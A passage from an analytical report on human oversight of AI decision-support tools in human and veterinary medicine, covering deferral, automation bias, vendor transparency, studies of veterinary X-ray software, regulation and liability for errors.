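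Premise 2 credits the practitioner with most of what the simulation omitted. The study is strong evidence that doctors should not expect to reason better than these systems from a written record, but it barely tests what a doctor learns from a patient in the room. Evidence on that is coming. Inc. Russia reports that Google tested its own system, AMIE, in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched live. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which consenting patients will use its system alongside their usual care.

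### When nobody knows the answer

Microsoft could score its system because every case had a recorded diagnosis. A veterinarian who needs an antibiotic dose for a tortoise has no recorded answer to check a dose against. If the software leaves the decision to her because nobody has studied the drug in tortoises, she opens a handbook that took its dose from another species, so she has no more evidence than the software had.

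This problem arises when medicine itself lacks the evidence. If developers have never tested a tool on rabbits, a veterinarian who has examined several hundred of them has relevant knowledge that the tool lacks, and if a fact about the patient is missing, she can phone the owner. But when medicine lacks the evidence, her chance of error may be the same as the tool's. If so, under the deferral threshold, handing her the case adds a burden without making an error less likely.

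The vet's ability to follow up may still justify deferring to her. She can start with a low dose, see the tortoise again on Thursday and change the treatment if it has stopped eating. Software could recommend the same plan, but someone would still have to examine the tortoise.

Another reason to involve the practitioner is that when the evidence favours neither option, the choice depends more on what the owner wants. One owner might accept a risk of kidney damage for a better chance of a cure, while another would rather avoid injections altogether. This reason applies even if the practitioner is no better than the software at judging which treatment works.

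Independent decisions can also prevent everyone from making the same mistake. Suppose two doses look equally sensible, but one damages the kidneys and nobody knows which. If software recommends a single dose for 1,000 tortoises, there is an even chance that all of them or none of them get the harmful one. If their veterinarians choose for themselves and split evenly, 500 get it. The expected number is 500 in both cases, but only the split lets someone compare the two groups and find out which dose is worse. That benefit depends on somebody collecting the records, which busy clinics seldom have time to do. A trial that assigned the doses at random would be a far better way to find out.

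If follow-up, the owner's wishes and the chance to learn make no difference in a case, handing the decision to the practitioner seems to achieve nothing, and the software might as well suggest one of the doses and label it a guess.

The wording of a deferral also matters, because "Consult your veterinarian" implies that the veterinarian knows the answer. If the tool instead says "No trial has tested this drug in tortoises," both she and the owner learn that she has no trial evidence for that species.

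### Catching errors in time

A practitioner often doesn't need to understand an algorithm to see that it is wrong. If the software reports a mass in a lung that a surgeon removed last year, anyone who knows the patient's history will reject the finding. The software's false alarms did not mislead the very experienced readers of brain scans described in the previous section.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) opens with a doctor who notices a probable error. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. A doctor who notices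 a probable error therefore also needs to be able to act on it without taking on most of the risk herself.

The article mainly criticises what it calls a "fragile assumption", that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably find and correct the errors of complex AI systems. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* summarises their reasons. Clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day and cannot stay alert to every output. Most lack the technical and statistical training to judge how a model works. Language models can also produce fluent explanations that hide factual errors.

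In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call this kind of oversight more symbolic reassurance than real protection. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors and dentists against claims, warns in an article on dentistry (2025) that treating the human as the ultimate safeguard overestimates how reliable people are.

The EDPS report explains how oversight can fail even when a person has formal power to intervene. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. The report's closest medical case is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. According to the EDPS, Watson's makers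 counted on oncologists to catch such errors, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. Explanations may not help either. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, cited in the report, wrong advice about antidepressants lowered accuracy when it came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Some of the difficulty would remain in a well-run hospital. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. AHRQ points out that people also become less vigilant when they rarely see an error.

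The EDPS report collects failures of oversight, many of them from welfare offices, policing and aviation. It does not count the errors that people caught, so it shows that oversight can fail but not how often. The makers of most medical tools do not know how often oversight fails with their tools either. The bladder cancer review cites a study of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA, of which only 8% were evaluated with a human in the loop, so regulators and hospitals take premise 3 on trust for the rest.

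Defenders of oversight can reply, as the EDPS does, that it fails because organisations set it up badly. The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research: the person must have a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. A commentary by researchers from Duke Health and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, gives a similar list that also includes time to assess the tool's output. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review on gynaecological cancer, is more specific about the information needed, arguing that a clinician who cannot see a model's uncertainty, its training context or its results in different groups of patients is not really overseeing it.

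These conditions are sensible, but hospitals usually buy the software to save time. If the radiologist still has to spend three minutes on each scan, the hospital gets a second opinion but no extra capacity. That is seldom what the vendor promised, though it may be worth paying for.

Price suggests giving the clinician a narrower job. He told Michigan Law, his university's law school, that a hospital should decide what it expects the human to do, because explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different task from checking that it is accurate. A hospital could reasonably ask a doctor to confirm that the scan belongs to this patient, that the finding fits the examination and that nothing rules out the treatment, but not to work out whether the software has learned the wrong feature.

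Premise 3 is plausible with that limit. Practitioners can catch errors that conflict with something they can observe, if they have the time and will not suffer for speaking up. Their approval does little to guard against other errors. The EDPS therefore advises organisations to treat a system as if it acted alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

### Values, and someone to answer for the decision

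For the 84-year-old woman on dialysis who fell and hurt her hip, whether the hip is broken is a question of fact, but the decision to operate also depends on her values. Suppose surgery would give her a 60% chance of walking again and a 10% chance of dying within a month, and without it she would almost certainly never leave her bed. Two women with these odds could choose differently without either making a mistake.

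More generally, France's data protection authority, CNIL, considers automated systems inadequate for decisions that involve ethics, social context and long-term consequences as well as estimates of likelihood (*Human supervision and decision support systems*, 2024). Many patients seem to agree. In a survey of people with cancer described in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, 84% chose the continued involvement of health professionals as something that would make AI more acceptable to them, making it the most popular answer.

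The other half of premise 4 concerns accountability. A doctor can explain her decision to the woman's family, apologise for a mistake and lose her licence for a bad enough one, but software can do none of this. In KevinMD's *AI governance in health care* (2026), a physician argues that liability, ethical accountability and professional duty do not transfer to a tool, so a system that quietly takes decisions away from clinicians only hides the risk.

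Both halves are open to challenge. The patients in the survey may want a doctor involved because they believe it makes their care safer. If so, their preference depends partly on premise 3, and some might change their minds if the software did better without a doctor. Doctors also sometimes misjudge what their patients value. For example, a surgeon who likes operating may mistake a patient's polite silence for consent.

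The practitioner's accountability can also mean little in practice. A London general practitioner (GP) interviewed for *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care* described a tool that listed cancers to worry about. The GP first felt that the tool had taken the responsibility away, then realised that the doctor still had to act on everything it listed. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton and colleagues (2024) call people in this position "liability sinks". Blaming a doctor for an estimate she had no means of checking gives the patient someone to be angry with but does not improve the decision.

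The best reply is to separate the estimate from the choice. Software can estimate the chance that the woman's hip is broken and her odds of surviving surgery. The doctor can then explain those odds, find out what she cares about and take responsibility for the plan they agree on. The people who built, tested and bought the software can be responsible for the estimate.

Premise 4 therefore supports leaving the choice of treatment with the patient and her doctor, however accurate the software becomes. It gives the doctor no reason to reread a scan if the software reads scans better than the doctor does. It also matters little when nearly all patients would want the same treatment, such as antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia. The premise is harder to apply in veterinary medicine, because the owner chooses for the animal and the veterinarian may have to speak up for the animal.

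### Testing and monitoring by institutions

Critics of making the practitioner the final check disagree about what should replace her. Price argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that making the physician ultimately responsible no longer fits how medicine and its technology work. He would rather have regulators and medical organisations test whether a tool can work with very little input from clinicians. Experts could audit random samples of its output after release.

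His main reason is access. Suppose software can detect eye disease in a town with no ophthalmologist. If an ophthalmologist has to confirm every result, the town is no better off. A rule that looks cautious in a teaching hospital may mean no diagnosis in a place without specialists.

According to the bladder cancer review, Toro-Tobon and colleagues also want institutions to do more, but they would keep the clinician involved. They recommend multidisciplinary governance committees, continuing audits of algorithms, and design work that includes the tool's users. They also want clear accountability rules so that frontline doctors do not carry all the legal risk.

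Institutions can find the errors that practitioners are worst at finding. An audit of a few thousand films could reveal that software relies on the wrong feature. But an audit usually comes too late for the patient whose film the software misread, and it requires staff and money. The Regulatory Review reports Price's own concern that smaller and poorer hospitals cannot do this work and rely on their clinicians instead. An audit also cannot help much with shared ignorance, because the auditors would have to know the right dose for a tortoise before they could mark the software's dose as wrong.

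### A second independent reader

A second reader protects the individual patient more directly. The software and a clinician each assess the case independently, and another person settles any disagreement. *Cervical Cancer Screening in the HPV-Vaccinated and Digital Era* recommends a version of this for pilot projects, with mandatory human review whenever the AI and the expert differ. It puts the usual disagreement rate below 5%, so the extra work would be modest. *Balancing Innovation and Control*, an article on the EU AI Act, proposes that vetted clinicians from outside the case verify AI answers, with more oversight where the possible harm is greater.

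Reading independently avoids much of the automation bias in the earlier experiments, because the clinician has no advice to follow. How much it helps depends on whether the software and the clinician make different mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong about a yes-or-no finding on 8% of films and the radiologist on 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.4% of films, and they disagree on about 12%. A third reader who is wrong on 5% of the disputed films would bring the final error rate to about 1%.

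Now suppose that some films are so blurred that both readers misread them, and that both are wrong on 3% of all films. They disagree on 7%, and the final error rate is about 3.4%. The software and the radiologist are as accurate as before, but the arrangement prevents far fewer errors. A low rate of disagreement doesn't necessarily mean there are few errors, because two readers who make the same mistakes also agree.

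A person still has to read every film in full, so this approach is not feasible for a clinic with one veterinarian and no radiologist. It also does not help when both readers lack the same knowledge. Two veterinarians who look up the same extrapolated dose will agree, but their agreement is not evidence that the dose is right.

### Tools whose makers accept responsibility

The boldest proposal is to let some tools decide alone. Technology investors and executives Vinod and Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse, because AI alone could outperform both doctors and doctors who use AI. EMARKETER reports that they expect the gap to widen as the technology improves and physicians lose skills. On diagnosis from records, the Microsoft results fit their argument. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026)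 notes that on complex reasoning tasks, AI systems can outperform people who have access to the same systems, but that such tests do not cover the breadth of clinical practice.

*Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises the makers of medical software, argues that manufacturers have come to depend on the clinician in the loop as a way to push risk onto users. Where the evidence is good enough, Hardian wants manufacturers to claim that clinicians can "rely" on a tool, not merely "review" its output. It says that Skin Analytics has already shown this to be possible. Hardian also suggests letting some tools work in the background, such as Oxipit's software, which reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from the radiologist's list, while a person regularly audits a sample. Oxipit is a Hardian client, so Hardian has an interest in praising it, but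 the product holds a European certificate for this use.

Telling doctors that they can rely on a tool has an advantage over the present arrangement because it gives the company a reason to find the tool's mistakes first. A company that tells doctors to check everything can sell a mediocre tool and blame them for its mistakes. However, a claim on a label does not by itself compensate an injured patient, and compensation is a separate legal matter.

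Oxipit's software also does less than the word "autonomous" suggests. It handles only the films it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists, a form of selective prediction. The danger is an abnormal film classified as normal with high confidence, because no radiologist will see it unless it falls in the audited sample. The maker therefore has to show that such errors are very rare, which takes a great many films with known diagnoses.

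A company can collect those films for human chests, but not yet for tortoises or for 84-year-olds on dialysis with an unusual fracture. The first tools to be trusted in this way will probably handle common conditions where the evidence is already good. The cases with the thinnest evidence will stay with the practitioner, if only because no maker can show that its tool is safe to use on them without oversight.

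## Decision support in animal health

Oxipit holds a European certificate for software that reports some human chest X-rays without a radiologist. A company selling similar software for dogs needs no such certificate in the United States, Canada or most of Europe. Veterinarians who buy it have to do more of the checking themselves, which is harder with animal patients.

### Patients, owners and euthanasia

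A veterinarian may learn of a mistake later than a doctor would, when it is harder to undo, because animals can't say that something still hurts. A woman whose doctor has missed a fracture can phone to say that her hip still hurts. The veterinarian depends on what the owner notices and thinks to mention, and a rabbit in pain may just sit still.

Animal patients also vary far more in shape and size than human ones. AAVSB's *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025), a paper from the association of North American licensing boards, gives the example of software that may misdiagnose an English bulldog because it was not trained on skull X-rays from a wide range of breeds. Trials are scarce even in dogs, and the dose for an exotic pet may be based on data from another species.

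An animal's owner chooses its treatment and usually pays for it. Suppose surgery for a Labrador costs £4,000 and the owner has £1,000. Software that recommends only surgery gives her no option she can afford, while a list of options might include fluids tonight and another X-ray in the morning. The British Veterinary Association (BVA), in its 2025 policy position on AI, worries about tools that decide which animals are worth treating. A program could learn to do this without anyone intending it. If the owners of old cats have seldom paid for an operation, a program trained on those cats' records may stop suggesting it.

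Euthanasia is an ordinary option in veterinary practice, and the BVA holds that AI should not make life-or-death decisions. One reason is that these decisions are irreversible. Another is that euthanasia distorts the data. Suppose 100 dogs come in with a bleeding spleen, and the owners of 60 choose euthanasia because the outlook seems poor. Of the 40 that have surgery, 20 survive. A program that counts every death will estimate the risk of dying at 80%, although half of the dogs that had surgery survived. An owner who sees "80%" is more likely to choose euthanasia, which adds another death to the records.

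The 50% figure isn't quite right either, because the treated dogs may have been the healthier ones. Developers should at least record euthanasia separately from other deaths and show owners how many treated animals the survival figure is based on.

### Herds and antibiotics

On a farm, one error can affect every animal. AAVSB gives the hypothetical example of a wearable monitor trained on Tennessee fainting goats, a breed that stiffens and sometimes falls over when startled. The monitor would learn that occasional collapse is normal, so in a herd of another breed it might not send an alert when a sick animal collapsed. AAVSB nevertheless rates AI-connected herd surveillance as low risk. That rating seems inconsistent with its example, because a farmer who relies on the monitor may check each animal less often.

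Treating food animals also affects people beyond the farm, through drug residues in milk and meat and bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Suppose software on a dairy farm checks 400 cows for udder infections, and 20 have one. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it flags 18 infected cows and 19 healthy ones. If the farmer treats every flagged cow, 19 cows get antibiotics they don't need, and their milk is discarded.

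The veterinarian could instead treat the visibly ill cows at once and have the others' milk cultured, which takes about a day. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whose losses count. The farmer pays for the wasted milk but bears almost none of the harm from antibiotic resistance, which affects everyone. If the developer set the software's threshold by the farmer's losses alone, it would recommend antibiotics too readily.

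The veterinarian may not be free to choose the dose, either. In the European Union, Article 106(1) of the regulation on veterinary medicines requires each product to be used according to its official description. In *Tailored prescription and use of veterinary medicinal products by veterinarians*, the Federation of Veterinarians of Europe (FVE) objects to strict enforcement of this rule, arguing that it can stop a veterinarian from adapting the dose or length of treatment even when there is a good clinical reason. If the authorities do enforce it strictly, the law will largely determine the dose even when a tool leaves that choice to the veterinarian.

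### No review before sale

US law defines medical devices to include products for animals as well as people. But the FDA requires no premarket approval of any kind for animal devices, according to its page *How FDA Regulates Animal Devices*. Companies that make only animal devices don't have to register with the agency, list their products or report problems after sale. The FDA can act against an animal device that is misbranded or adulterated, and it encourages veterinarians to report defects.

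That page does not mention software, but AAVSB applies the same rule to AI and concludes that North America has no federal premarket requirement for veterinary AI. A program that checks a person's CT scan for an obstruction is always a device under the FDA's first criterion and may need clearance, while the same program for dogs can be sold without it. AAVSB warns that if a product has clearance for people, the FDA's review did not cover its use in animals.

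Canada's exclusion is even plainer, because the Government of Canada's *Medical Devices Regulations* (1998) leave "any device that is intended for use in relation to animals" out of the definition of a medical device. The College of Veterinarians of Ontario, which licenses the province's veterinarians, notes an exception for some equipment that uses energy, such as imaging machines and lasers, in *Use of Medical Devices Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An X-ray machine may therefore be subject to federal oversight while the software that interprets its images is not.

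The EU's main device law, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers devices "for human use". The Danish Medicines Agency's *Medical devices used for animals* (2011, updated 2019) confirms that veterinary devices need no CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. A few member states have had their own rules. Article 14 of the AI Act probably does not cover veterinary software either, because medical software becomes high-risk under that Act through the device law, which excludes software for animals.

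In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices for people, and the Veterinary Medicines Directorate oversees medicines for animals. Veterinary devices do not always fall clearly under either body, according to the pet-care site Vet Help Direct. The British Veterinary Association wants the directorate and the profession's regulator to take charge of veterinary AI, and believes the directorate has the power to consider it. The government's *Summary of responses to the call for evidence* (2025) describes the relevant law in terms of medicines and medicated feed, so the directorate might need new powers first.

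Consumer law offers some protection. The MHRA's *Borderlines with medical devices and other products in Great Britain* states that products outside the device rules must still be safe for their intended purpose. But no government official tests the software before clinics use it on sick animals.

### What vendors disclose

Because no regulator asks for evidence, a buyer depends on what the company publishes. In *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, Brundage (2026) searched for clinical AI products on sale to North American veterinarians in November 2025 and found 71. Nineteen analysed images, and 47 worked with language, for instance by writing up a consultation or suggesting diagnoses. The other five did more specialised jobs, such as guiding cancer treatment.

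Brundage saved a copy of each vendor's website and gave it one point for each of 25 items it disclosed. The items included the number of training cases, the animals' species and breeds, sensitivity and specificity, known failure modes, and whether the software can decline to diagnose an unfamiliar case. The mean score was 6.4%. Forty-five vendors (63.3%) disclosed none of the items, so their customers could not learn from the website whether the product ever declines to give a diagnosis.

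| Disclosed publicly | Imaging (19 products) | Language (47 products) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures or peer-reviewed evidence | 7 | 1 |
| A test set separate from the training data | 5 | 1 |
| Confidence intervals | 3 | 0 |
| Known ways of failing | 1 | 0 |
| Species, breed, age and sex of the training animals | 0 | 1 |

Only one of the 71 vendors reported which animals were in its training data, and its product processed language. A veterinarian with an X-ray of a bulldog could not find out from any imaging vendor's public documents how many bulldogs were in its software's training data.

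Low scores don't prove that the products are inaccurate. Brundage counted only information that anyone could read without a sales call or a confidentiality agreement, and gave no credit for claims such as "95% accurate" without a supporting study. Some vendors may have good evidence that they show to customers privately. Brundage also did all the scoring alone, though a second pass over 14 products gave nearly the same results. Still, a veterinarian comparing five products in an evening has only the public documents to go on.

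Published evidence can also mislead. Brundage found that imaging vendors often cite a study of one finding, such as fluid around the lungs, while selling software that they claim can detect dozens. Even an excellent study of fluid around the lungs may not show how well the software detects other findings, such as obstructions.

Many of the language products both take notes and give advice, which creates a less obvious risk that omissions in the notes will distort the advice. Suppose the owner mentions that a toy is missing, and the software leaves this out of its notes. If it then suggests diagnoses from those notes, it may rank obstruction too low. Nothing in the notes shows the omission, so the veterinarian has to remember the toy herself. Brundage cites a study of similar software in human medicine in which 70% of draft notes contained errors.

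### Two tests of X-ray software

Independent researchers have begun to supply some of the missing figures. In *Pilot study*, Ma, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) at Murdoch University in Australia sent abdominal X-rays of 53 dogs to six commercial AI services. The X-rays came from general practices, and the team confirmed each diagnosis by surgery, post-mortem examination, further tests or the response to treatment. The services found between 23% and 69% of small intestinal obstructions, depending on the product.

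The obstruction software in the earlier examples had a sensitivity of 90%, so it missed two of the 20 obstructions among 1,000 vomiting dogs at the invented general practice. The services in this test would miss between 6 and 15 of them. If their specificity were also 80%, a dog that the worst service didn't flag would have a 1.9% risk of obstruction, only slightly lower than the 2% risk before the service was used.

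The study is small, however. The two percentages would fit a group of 13 obstructed dogs, with the worst service finding three and the best finding nine. With so few dogs, the best service's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Only two of the 53 dogs had nothing wrong with them, so the study can't show how often the services raise false alarms. The researchers submitted the films between September and December 2024, and the companies may have improved their software since.

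An earlier study, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025), was much more favourable. It compared one product, SignalRAY, with 11 specialist radiologists and found that SignalRAY performed almost as well as the best of them. The table compares the two studies. SignalRAY's accuracy is calculated from its sensitivity and specificity.

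| | Ma and colleagues | Ndiaye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Six services, late 2024 | SignalRAY, July 2022 |
| Patients | 53 dogs from general practices | 40 dogs and 10 cats from a hospital archive |
| Who or what settled the right answer | Surgery, other tests or response to treatment | Majority view of the radiologists and the software |
| Share abnormal | 51 of 53 dogs | 16% of findings |
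| Accuracy | 70–90% | About 90% |
| Abnormal findings detected | 28–78% | 69% |

The two studies' results agree more closely than their conclusions. SignalRAY missed almost a third of the abnormal findings, while the median radiologist missed fewer than a fifth. SignalRAY's overall accuracy was high because 84% of the findings were normal, and it correctly identified 94.4% of those. If 51 of every 53 cases had been abnormal, as in the Murdoch test, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an accuracy of only 70%. This comparison is rough because Ndiaye and colleagues counted single findings, while the Murdoch accuracy figures are for whole dogs.

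Accuracy is a poor measure in both studies. A program that labelled everything normal would have scored 84% in the first, and one that labelled every dog ill would have scored 96% in the second, which is higher than any of the six services scored.

A published response, *Commentary: Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (2025), criticises Ndiaye and colleagues on several grounds. Its authors appear to include three of the Murdoch researchers, so it is not an outside opinion on the disagreement, but its main objections are sound:

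- The software helped to decide the right answers against which Ndiaye and colleagues then marked it.
- Nobody checked those answers against surgery or what later happened to the animals.
- The radiologists lost marks for leaving out trivial abnormalities, as they often do in practice.
- The statistical test treated more than 16,000 findings as independent, although they came from only 50 cases.

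Including the software's own vote in the answer it was marked against probably had a limited effect. An average of between five and six radiologists read each case, so the software's vote could change the answer only when they were almost evenly split. The lack of outside confirmation matters more. If most of the radiologists missed a faint obstruction, the study would have counted the case as normal and marked the software correct for missing it too.

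According to the commentary, the software might help to confirm normal cases where resources are limited, but its sensitivity is too low for screening. Veterinarians need to know how often a "normal" result is correct, which depends heavily on sensitivity. In the study by Ndiaye and colleagues, about 94% of the findings that the software labeled normal were normal, compared with 84% of all findings. A normal result is therefore useful, but not reliable enough to justify sending home a dog that keeps vomiting.

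Neither study shows how well today's products work. SignalRAY's maker updates it continuously and gives it no version numbers, so a clinic cannot tell whether the program it now uses resembles the one researchers tested.

### What professional bodies ask of veterinarians

Professional bodies agree that the veterinarian stays responsible. The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, which regulates British veterinarians, agreed its advice on AI in April 2026, according to *Standards and Advice* (2026). This advice, *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in practice*, allows AI as an aid but calls it inappropriate to delegate clinical decisions wholly to a tool. In Ontario, a veterinarian who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. In a joint statement, the American and European colleges of veterinary radiologists urge caution and want AI to augment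 veterinarians' work, according to Animal Health Digest's *ACVR, ECVDI issue position statement on artificial intelligence* (2025).

Veterinary bodies differ in how much they expect a veterinarian to find out about an AI tool. The College of Veterinarians of Ontario wants her to know about the tool's design and training data, and suggests asking the vendor how it tested the tool and monitors its performance. AAVSB goes further and tells veterinarians to avoid AI devices that do not readily provide performance data, though it acknowledges that veterinary companies don't typically report this information. By Brundage's count, 12 of the 19 imaging vendors published no accuracy figures, so a veterinarian who followed AAVSB's advice strictly and relied on public documents would rule out most of these vendors.

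Even so, 21% of veterinarians in a BVA survey said they used AI in clinical practice. The most common use was reading and reporting X-rays, at 44%, according to MRCVSonline's *Artificial intelligence goes under the spotlight at BVA Live*.

AAVSB also has the strictest rule on consent. It asks for the owner's written agreement each time AI contributes to a clinical decision. The veterinarian should explain her experience with the tool, its training data and its known limits, and offer an alternative without AI. This respects the owner's right to choose, and AAVSB reasonably expects owners to care more about AI's role in checking whether cancer has spread than in reading a routine X-ray. But a clinic that takes 15 X-rays a day would have this conversation 15 times, and the veterinarian usually couldn't explain the training data because the vendor has not described it. The BVA leaves more to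 each practice, which should have a policy on how it tells clients about AI and when it seeks their consent.

The BVA wants a person in the loop for any use that involves professional judgement, and would limit automation to administration and clearly low-risk tasks. The AAVSB rules apply mainly to veterinarians, but the BVA also makes demands of companies, including confidence scores and external validation.

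### A draft standard for vendors

The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance, a British group, has drafted a list of 23 kinds of information that companies should disclose. The draft, *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice* (2026), also sorts tools into three bands. The RCVS and a software company called Digital Practice lead the group, according to the RCVS's *Transparency Alliance consults the veterinary professions on responsible AI framework*.

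| Risk band | Tools |
|---|---|
| Low | Booking, reminders and other administration |
| Moderate | Note-taking and decision support, where a veterinary professional clearly makes the decision |
| High | Tools that influence or produce triage, diagnosis or treatment, or act with some autonomy |

Several of the requests would give a veterinarian what she needs to judge a deferral. The Alliance asks vendors to explain how the tool shows uncertainty, how it flags cases that are low-confidence or outside its scope, and whether a user can accept its output automatically. For diagnostic tools, it also asks for sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and for how common the disease was among the test animals. A practice could then work out that a tool whose flags are right 53% of the time at a referral hospital might be right only 8% of the time in its own consulting room.

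The bands overlap, though. The obstruction alarm belongs in the moderate band because it supports a decision that the veterinarian makes, but it also belongs in the high band because it influences diagnosis. In the draft, the only difference in requirements is that a high-risk tool needs a full account of its evidence base, such as peer-reviewed studies or independent review, while a moderate-risk tool needs a lighter one. The vendor proposes the band and the practice checks it. A vendor with little independent evidence therefore has a reason to propose "moderate".

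The Alliance's consultation closed on 6 July 2026. In its response, the BVA (2026) supported the draft and every proposed way of using it, from a voluntary register to certification by outside auditors. It also asked for independent funding, so that developers would not seem to be paying to "mark their own homework". Because the draft sets no minimum accuracy, a vendor could honestly complete all 23 entries without showing that its tool works well, though a blank beside "species tested" would be easy to see.

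### A general practitioner without a specialist

Most of these duties depend on the veterinarian being able to tell when the software is wrong. The Alliance wants the person overseeing a tool to be competent to challenge its output, and wants that person to be a veterinary surgeon where the output leads towards a diagnosis. These requirements do not distinguish a radiologist from a general practitioner who has little training in reading difficult films.

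Brundage argues that the distinction between specialists and generalists is crucial because specialists may be better at resisting wrong advice in their own field. The brain-scan experiments are consistent with this for false alarms, but even experienced breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them. The AAVSB partly agrees with Brundage. It says that a veterinarian with no training in reading MRI scans should not rely on AI to make diagnostic decisions from them, and that a skilled expert should always be available to review doubtful results.

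Veterinary radiologists are scarce. Ndiaye and colleagues put the combined membership of the American and European radiology colleges at under 2,000. Clinics can send X-rays to a radiologist online, as RapidRead does with some findings, but the owner may not be able to afford it, or the dog may need treatment before the radiologist can reply. The RCVS tells veterinarians to stay within their competence and refer cases responsibly, but they can refer a case only if a suitable specialist is available.

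A general practitioner can meet some of the duties alone, even if she reads the film no better than the software does. She can ask the vendor for the missing figures and refuse to buy if she gets none. She can examine the dog before looking at the software's answer, tell the owner that no radiologist has seen the film, and record why she agreed or disagreed with the result.

A vet can also test the software herself by uploading 20 old X-rays of dogs whose obstructions a surgeon later confirmed. Software that detects only 60% of obstructions would have less than a 1% chance of finding 18 or more of them, so even a small practice could spot a tool that weak. The test would somewhat overstate the software's detection rate, because the dogs that reached surgery probably had the more obvious obstructions. She would need to repeat it after each update, and the company may not tell her about updates.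 She could not run the test for rabbits unless she had enough X-rays of rabbits with confirmed obstructions.

A veterinarian cannot know whether a tool suits her patient if the vendor won't describe the animals it was trained on, and she cannot reliably correct a subtle misreading of an image she was never trained to read. A licensing board that requires her to do both is asking for something only the vendor or a specialist can supply. It could more fairly require her to show that she asked the vendor for this information, did not treat a missing flag as an all-clear, and sought help when the dog's condition did not fit the result.

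When a decision-support tool cannot read an X-ray in a teaching hospital, the film goes to a radiologist. In a clinic without one, it goes back to the vet who bought the software for help with such films. The vet needs a message that explains why the software could not answer and what to try next, such as a sharper film from the other side, an ultrasound scan, or a second X-ray in a few hours to see whether the gas in the dog's intestine has moved.

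## Who answers for an error

Suppose nobody notices the stone in the Labrador's intestine, and the dog dies at home. The software did not flag the X-ray, the veterinarian only glanced at it, and the clinic had booked her a new patient every eight minutes. The owner asks whose fault it was, which could mean any of four things.

Anything that made a difference to the outcome helped to cause it, including the missing flag and the crowded schedule. A person is to blame only if she also did something wrong that she could have avoided. If the stone was too faint for any careful veterinarian to see, the veterinarian who missed it is not to blame. She is still accountable, because she has to explain her decision to the owner, and perhaps to her licensing board, and accept the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation. An employer can be liable for a mistake that none of its managers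 could have prevented. A veterinarian who never opened the film may owe nothing if the dog recovers anyway.

Doctors often expect to take all the blame for an error. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reasoned that the doctor is supposed to oversee the AI, so a suicide after bad advice from the AI would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Radiologists are more divided. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

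### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. Canadian courts compare the doctor with a reasonable and prudent physician of similar specialty and training, and take the setting and available resources into account, according to *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*. By that test, a general practitioner working alone at night doesn't have to meet the same standard as a radiologist in a teaching hospital.

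An employer normally pays for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for instance if it buys a tool without checking it or gives staff only ten seconds to review each scan.

The maker of a tool can be negligent too, but under product liability law an injured person often doesn't have to prove carelessness. She has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. She faces two more obstacles in American law. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product or a service, and under the "learned intermediary" rule, a company that sells drugs or devices can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors.

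In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) considered how American negligence law would apply to a doctor who gets advice from AI. They expected courts to keep comparing the doctor's treatment with standard care. The table applies that test to the four situations in which the patient is harmed.

| The AI recommends | The doctor | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
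|---|---|---|
| Standard care, but it is wrong for this patient | Follows the advice | No |
| Unusual care, and it is wrong for this patient | Follows the advice | Yes |
| Standard care, and it is right for this patient | Rejects the advice | Yes |
| Unusual care, but it is right for this patient | Rejects the advice | No |

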